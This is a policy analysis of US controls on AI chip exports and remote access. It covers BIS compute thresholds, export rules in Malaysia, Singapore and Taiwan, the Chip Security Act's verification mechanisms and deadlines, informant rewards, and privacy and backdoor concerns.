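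A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

BIS also applies a second test, based on the share of a data centre that a Chinese company uses. Suppose that a data centre in Japan has 2,000 H100s:

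- If a Chinese company rents 700 of them, it has access to about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit.
- If it rents 800, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP, and the control applies.
- If it rents 600 at a smaller site with only 1,000 H100s, it uses just 9.5 million TPP but 60 percent of the site. BIS would then treat the chips as exported for a Chinese company, which also requires a licence.

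BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train a single large model on them without linking the sites.

The exporter is supposed to find out who the data centre's customers are. It must obtain information about how the data centre checks them, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This is much better than a system in which exporters could benefit from knowing as little as possible. However, the presumption doesn't address a data centre that supplies a convincing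 but false customer list, which presents the exporter with the same problem as a false end-user statement.

The exporter must also warn the recipient that providing this kind of access later will require permission from BIS. Data centres that already provided a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman points out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter files details with BIS. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

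BIS says some of this rental business was already illegal because the 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent has always covered chips used mainly by such a company over the internet. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to disclose the violations voluntarily. But the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention remote access, and many companies believed they were complying with it. Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past deals are open to challenge.

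Remote use of a lawfully placed chip leaves its provenance intact. When the Chinese company in the example increases its use from 700 chips to 800, no chip moves, so all 2,000 would still pass an inspection and a location check. To detect the change, an investigator would need the data centre's contracts, bills and usage logs. A law that requires location checks will therefore do little about remote access. Nor will customer checks do much to stop someone from secretly shipping a server out.

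### Rules in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

US officials have limited powers in the countries through which smugglers send chips, so much depends on local law.

| Country | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Since July 2025, a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. It also plans to make data centres disclose their imports of controlled GPUs and their electricity use | The permit doesn't help if a smuggler declares the chips as something else, and the disclosure law isn't in force |
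| Singapore | Accurate customs declarations, and permits for goods on its own control list | It doesn't generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls |
| Taiwan | A permit to export strategic high-tech goods, and government approval for sales to listed companies, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | A pass-through company can hide a listed buyer |

Taiwan's system is the closest to the American one, because sending a controlled server to a forbidden buyer can be an offence under Taiwanese law. Singapore has relied more on fraud laws. In 2025 it charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fraud charges can work against smugglers who use false papers, but they may be harder to apply to a company that buys chips honestly and later resells them.

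Malaysia's permit requirement at least gives the Malaysian authorities grounds to act on undeclared re-exports of American AI chips. Exporters must give 30 days' notice, which would give officials time to ask them about the buyer. Officials could more easily notice exports without a permit if they knew which chips had arrived, but in December the government was still asking the United States for that information. Sharing the monthly reports and licence records with Malaysian customs would help and take little effort.

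The United States has given these governments some reason to cooperate. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five added countries, it considers how well each country controls its own exports and works with American investigators. The UAE has already benefited from promising to prevent diversion. In July 2026, BIS let the country's government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence. The Commerce Department may also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

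### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them to China or another country of concern. Its Republican sponsor, Huizenga, offered a detailed version for the House defence bill on 28 June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

This version covers chips and computers in the controlled categories, but only if someone designed or marketed them for data centres. That should leave out gaming cards like the RTX 4090. It also excludes ordinary processors, most network switch chips and anything inside the United States. The Commerce Department could accept several kinds of mechanism:

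- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- location verification that times a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that the chips are not in a country of concern.

The "attestations" in the bill are statements by the company, not signed answers from a chip. An American cloud company could make one about its data centre in Malaysia if it controlled, operated and repaired the chips itself. Accepting such a statement is reasonable for a large company with a lot to lose, but it is another certificate. The bill lets Commerce choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could accept statements from established cloud companies and require location checks and audits from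 new ones.

The effect of the Act therefore depends heavily on what Commerce chooses to do. The June text also allows but doesn't require Commerce to record each exported chip's location and current user, and to make designers, sellers and distributors supply that information. Such a record would effectively be a registry of AI chips.

If the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, the timetable will be:

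| Deadline | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends and what they would cost |
| 27 September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring the mechanisms |
| 31 December 2028 | Complete the first review of possible improvements, with three more to follow annually |

Commerce could then take up to two years after a review to require better mechanisms, so the first round could come as late as the end of 2030.

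The bill has become more flexible since its introduction in May 2025. The original version required location verification within 180 days and required licence holders to report promptly if they learned that someone had moved a chip or tampered with it. The June text gives Commerce a year and a choice of methods, and the final rule "may" include a duty to report chips that fail verification. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Rehman. The June version requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which makes it easier for an unenthusiastic department to do little.

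Making the report optional is a mistake. A failed location check is useful only if someone hears about it, and a seller that has lost track of a customer's chips may prefer not to tell BIS. The June text allows a reasonable period to fix a broken connection before any report is due, so mandatory reporting need not overwhelm BIS with reports of trivial faults.

Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare the defence bills that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by October. The Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, and negotiators then had to agree on a joint text. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, accepted the Act's inclusion. Eastland reported this the next day, adding that the bill had changed little and that Congress might release the text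 within days. As of 4 December, the final text was not public and the Act was not law. It will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House could still press for changes. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act.

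### Rewards for informants

People such as warehouse workers, accountants, repair technicians and compliance staff overruled by a manager can learn about a smuggling scheme without access to the chips' software. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay them for telling BIS. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of any large fine that their information led to, and the bill would protect them from retaliation by their employers. It follows the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid for tips about securities fraud for more than a decade.

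A fine as large as the one Applied Materials paid would bring an informant between $25 million and $76 million. That might persuade even a well-paid participant in a scheme to come forward, and smugglers would have to worry that anyone they employed might report them.

Increasing the chance of detection matters because fines alone may not deter smugglers. If investigators find 13 percent of smuggled chips, as the middle estimate of the total implies, then imposing the maximum fine of twice the goods' value in every case would cost smugglers, on average, only 26 percent of the value of everything smuggled. A smuggler who can make more than that in extra profit by selling to Chinese buyers would still come out ahead, apart from the risk of prison.

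Rewards based on fines work best against rich companies. If the culprit is a shell company with no assets, BIS and the informant may both get nothing. Congress could fix this by letting BIS pay a reward that doesn't depend on the fine, perhaps one based on the number of chips that investigators recover. BIS would also need staff to sort through false tips, but people would have little reason to invent them if BIS paid only for information that led to a penalty.

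### Cost, lost sales and untested technology

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can point out that the smuggling schemes described in court cases relied on false documents. The November rule calls for more documents, which smugglers can also forge, whereas a check after delivery tests whether the promises in them were true. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

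Supporters also have a good argument on cost. Even at the highest estimate, a year of location checks would add only 0.025 percent to the price of an H100. Chipmakers can reply that this estimate leaves out the work of dealing with failed checks. If one chip in 200 failed a monthly check for an innocent reason, a million exported chips would produce 5,000 false alarms a month. But chips at the same site tend to fail together, so an operator could explain many of the alarms at once. The total cost would still be small next to the price of the hardware.

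Lost sales are a more serious concern. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has long warned that export controls push foreign customers towards other suppliers. SIA (2024) reported that overseas markets made up about 75 percent of American chip sales. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, SIA (2025) argued that worldwide controls on mainstream products would undermine American leadership. A customer in Brazil that has to wait for a licence, explain who its clients are and install monitoring software may well consider Chinese chips.

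But the Chip Security Act is much narrower than the rule the association was criticising. It doesn't limit how many chips a country can buy, and it excludes consumer products. It could increase some sales, because Commerce would have to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Some of the sales chipmakers would lose are also ones they shouldn't make, such as sales to a company that plans to send the servers to China. Commerce could waive the requirements if foreign competition became a serious problem, but only after finding that they also conflicted with national security and that its other powers weren't enough.

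The industry's objection that Congress would be mandating untested technology is partly out of date. Nvidia now requires location software for some of its own customers, and in the June text the mandate covers only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. But nobody has shown how well these techniques withstand a determined smuggler. The bill requires Commerce to study how easily someone could defeat the mechanisms, how much that would cost and whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. This study comes in the second year, after the mandate has begun. Commerce should do it during the first 210 days, before deciding what to recommend.

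### Backdoors and surveillance

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but it didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that building in kill switches would help hackers.

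Timing a chip's reply doesn't require a backdoor and reveals nothing about the owner's data. The owner can see the exchange and block it. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security.

Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry. "Does not direct" is weaker than "forbids", and the bill leaves the government's other powers intact. Buyers also can't examine most of Nvidia's firmware, so they have to trust the company's description of it. A ban on using the mechanism to disable chips or read customers' data would address the first concern but remove a possible penalty for smugglers. Publishing the location software and letting outside experts test it would help with the second. A buyer that still refused could instead accept frequent inspections, which don't need new software on the chip.

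Lawful customers may also object to surveillance. Under the November rule, a cloud company has to tell its chip supplier about its customer checks, and the supplier may be a competitor or want to sell to those customers directly. Under the Chip Security Act, the US government could hold a list of every exported AI chip with its location and user. That list could include a hospital in Thailand that rents a few servers and has done nothing wrong.

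The reply is that the exporter usually knows the buyer's name and address already, and that a location check can be limited to whether or not the chip is in the permitted country. This is convincing for location but less so for a list of users, which is more than Commerce needs to detect diversion. Commerce could ask for the names of the companies that hold the hardware, and let the data centre or an independent auditor keep the records of who rents it unless there are grounds for suspicion. The June text requires the regulations to address countries with strict data-privacy laws, so an arrangement like this may be necessary anyway.

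### Are the deadlines too slow?

Other critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that AI is advancing too fast for such long deadlines. If smuggling continued at the rate in the middle estimate for 2024, about 140,000 more chips would reach China in the year before the requirement started. The requirement also applies only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after it starts, so a chip already in a Malaysian data centre wouldn't need a mechanism until its next legal transfer.

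There are good reasons not to require location software on every exported chip within a few months. If the first version failed at many honest sites, inspectors would waste time and opponents would have a strong argument for repeal. Counting servers needs no new technology, so the same caution doesn't apply. Rehman notes that the deadlines are upper limits, and BIS already attaches conditions to export licences. Without waiting for the final rule, BIS could make large new shipments to Malaysia, Thailand and the other three added countries conditional on a list of serial numbers and an independent count within 60 days of delivery.
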